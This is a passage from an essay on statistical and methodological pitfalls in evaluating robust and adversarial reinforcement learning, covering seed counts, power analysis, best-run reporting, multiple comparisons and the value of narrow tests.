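Even the choice of code can matter more than the adversary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings in three published implementations and got average returns of 1939, 834 and 205. In the first implementation, changing only the policy network's activation function raised the return from 1939 to 3041. The best RARL policy for HalfCheetah in 2017 led the best TRPO policy by 351. A weak implementation of the baseline could easily produce a larger lead, although this doesn't discredit RARL's.

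### Simple methods after careful tuning

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared simple methods, A2C and PPO, with specialized ones, EPOpt and RL², under the same conditions. EPOpt trains on the worst 10% of episodes, and RL² gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to the robot it is controlling. Every method trained for 15,000 episodes. The comparison used six tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, each in a default version, a version with randomly drawn physics and a version with more extreme physics.

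The researchers chose settings by the policy's success on the version it had trained on, so tests outside the training range did not influence the choice. They also repeated the entire search five times with new seeds, so the spread between repetitions includes luck in the tuning, which most studies leave out.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Similar physics" means training and testing on the random version. "New physics" combines three tests whose ranges differed from those used in training.

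| Method | Default | Similar physics | New physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the simple methods generalize better than the specialized ones. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but EPOpt with PPO did best on similar physics. On new physics, it trailed A2C by less than five points, or about 1.6 standard errors, a gap that could be due to chance.

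EPOpt improved on PPO for Hopper, HalfCheetah and a pendulum, and nearly doubled PPO's 40% success rate on Hopper with similar physics. It did worse than PPO on the other three tasks. Rajeswaran and colleagues had introduced EPOpt with experiments on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and their findings held up on those robots. The assumption that EPOpt would help on any task and with any learner did not hold up.

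Another simple method caught up with adversarial training directly. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied algorithms that reward the policy for keeping its actions varied. Their objective is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how random the policy's choice of action is and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. A policy that has practised many ways of doing a task can often still do it when something blocks one of them.

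The study compared the maximum-entropy algorithm SAC with two adversarial methods from Tessler and colleagues, using those methods' own tests with changed masses. With a large $\alpha$ and no adversary, SAC did at least about as well over five seeds. Part of this result may come from the learning algorithm, since Tessler and colleagues built on DDPG instead of SAC. The study also proves a guarantee of robustness to changed dynamics, but it applies only if training uses a more pessimistic reward than the one the user cares about.

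SAC, the usual baseline in several studies of adversarial training, already has some protection against disturbances, so a lead over SAC is more impressive than the same lead over DDPG. The amount of protection depends on the entropy coefficient $\alpha$. When Eysenbach and Levine moved an object in the middle of an episode, only the policy trained with the largest $\alpha$ withstood large shifts.

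The same correction happened in image classification on a larger scale. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that a carefully tuned standard method beat all previously published results, and that no specialized method beat its average by more than one percentage point under equal conditions. *ERM++* (2023) then improved the standard method by more than 5% through longer training, better starting weights and similar changes, again putting it ahead of the best specialized methods.

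Adversarial training sometimes retains its advantage under better experimental controls. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, gave random and learned disturbances the same channels and limits and reported an advantage for adversarial training. Stanton and colleagues' comparison with random noise also suggested an advantage.

### Five seeds and a gain of 500

Suppose a study trains two methods with five seeds each, the returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 800, and the new method's average is 500 higher. The standard error of that difference is

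$$\sqrt{\frac{800^2}{5}+\frac{800^2}{5}}\approx 506.$$

The gain is about one standard error. If the methods were equally good, a difference of at least 500 in either direction would occur in about 35% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −670 to 1,670, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large improvement. Running more episodes with the same ten policies wouldn't narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

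Henderson and colleagues showed this by training TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and splitting the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a standard test gave a probability of 0.0016 for such a difference arising by chance. The split was probably less rare than that, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division comes up in about 0.8% of random splits. But someone who saw only the two curves would have had no reason to suspect that they came from the same algorithm.

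The overstatement comes from which results researchers publish, because luck alone favours the baseline as often as the robust method. In the example above, a difference has to reach about 1,170 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the true gain is 500, only about one experiment in seven will pass, and each of those will show more than twice the true gain.

With about 41 seeds per method, an experiment would detect a true gain of 500 four times out of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) explains how to do this calculation, called a power analysis, for reinforcement learning. Forty-one runs per method are practical for Hopper but not for a large humanoid simulation. A study with fewer runs can still publish its confidence interval, so readers can see how wide a range of gains remains possible.

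### Best runs and many comparisons

Reporting only the best training run makes the problem worse. If scores have a standard deviation of 800 across runs, the best of five is typically about 930 above the average, compared with 465 for a method with the same average and half the spread. Reporting the best run therefore favors methods whose training is more erratic.

Choosing the top few runs from a larger number was common enough for Henderson and colleagues to warn against it. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports that several well-known codebases included a search for the best random seed.

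Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much such choices can distort a ranking. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples to see what a typical study would have found. They needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score across games precisely. The published scores had probably ranked one pair of algorithms in the wrong order. Another algorithm, CURL, had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's published result used the maximum score from several evaluations. When the researchers scored DER the same way, it far exceeded that result.

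Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. It is steadier than the median and less sensitive than the mean to one extreme result. But it discards the worst quarter of the results, which is a serious weakness in a robustness score. A policy that falls in a fifth of its episodes can have the same interquartile mean as one that never falls. Andam and colleagues use it for returns under attack. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial scored 4849 against one family of attackers with a standard deviation of 2002, so some episodes probably went very badly without lowering the score.

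Running many tests also produces false discoveries. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one difference passes the 5% threshold is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) evaluated 192 combinations of attacks and defences. With that many comparisons, about ten differences would pass the threshold even if no defence had any effect. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Trying many seeds and reporting only some of them also produces false discoveries, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can do this without noticing.

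The cells of a heatmap are not independent results if the same policies were tested in every cell. For example, a method might lead in 40 of 49 cells, with the same five policies tested in each. If those five training runs were lucky, the method will look good in most of the cells. The number of independent results is therefore closer to five than to 49.

A paper's choice of which robots to show can also determine which algorithm looks better. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, DDPG averaged 5037 on HalfCheetah and TRPO averaged 1255, but on Hopper DDPG averaged 1632 and TRPO averaged 2965.

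### How common the faults are

The clearest figures are for the number of random seeds. According to *How Many Random Seeds?*, every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were still normal. Research on robustness hasn't clearly improved since 2017, when one evaluation used 50 policies per method. In 2026, Lee and Lee used 20 seeds and Schott and colleagues used three.

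Surveys describe the other faults but don't count how often they occur. Zouitine and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Moos and colleagues on the need for standardized benchmarks in robust reinforcement learning. At that time, researchers mostly compared robust methods with non-robust ones and varied only a few physical parameters. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers often test robust policies in one-off environments that can be narrow or "over-fitted to the proposed algorithms". In 2026, Mohan and colleagues still found that most studies of adversarial attacks used their own code, with different attack strengths, scores and ways of reporting.

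None of this measures how often researchers choose settings using the same test whose results they report. Their papers often omit how they chose the settings, so a reader usually can't tell.

### When a narrow test is the right one

Narrow tests take little computation. Testing policies on a grid of mass and friction values requires no training beyond that of the policies themselves. Andam and colleagues used about 1,380 hours of processor time to train attackers for each method on each robot, and more than 33,000 hours in total, while training a policy took two to three hours. If every new idea first had to pass a test of that size, only well-funded groups could try new ideas.

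A narrow test can also isolate a mechanism. Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test changed only the adversary, so the drop in return had to come from overfitting. A broader test with changed masses and delayed commands would have been closer to real use, but the drop could then have had several other causes.

Many useful claims are narrow. An engineer whose robot will carry between zero and two kilograms, on a floor that never changes, needs to test the policy across exactly that range of loads. A study that trains new adversaries to push a hopping robot's foot with at most 3 newtons can fairly report that its policy withstands such pushes. The study overstates its result if the abstract calls the policy robust without saying that the pushes were limited to the foot and to 3 newtons.
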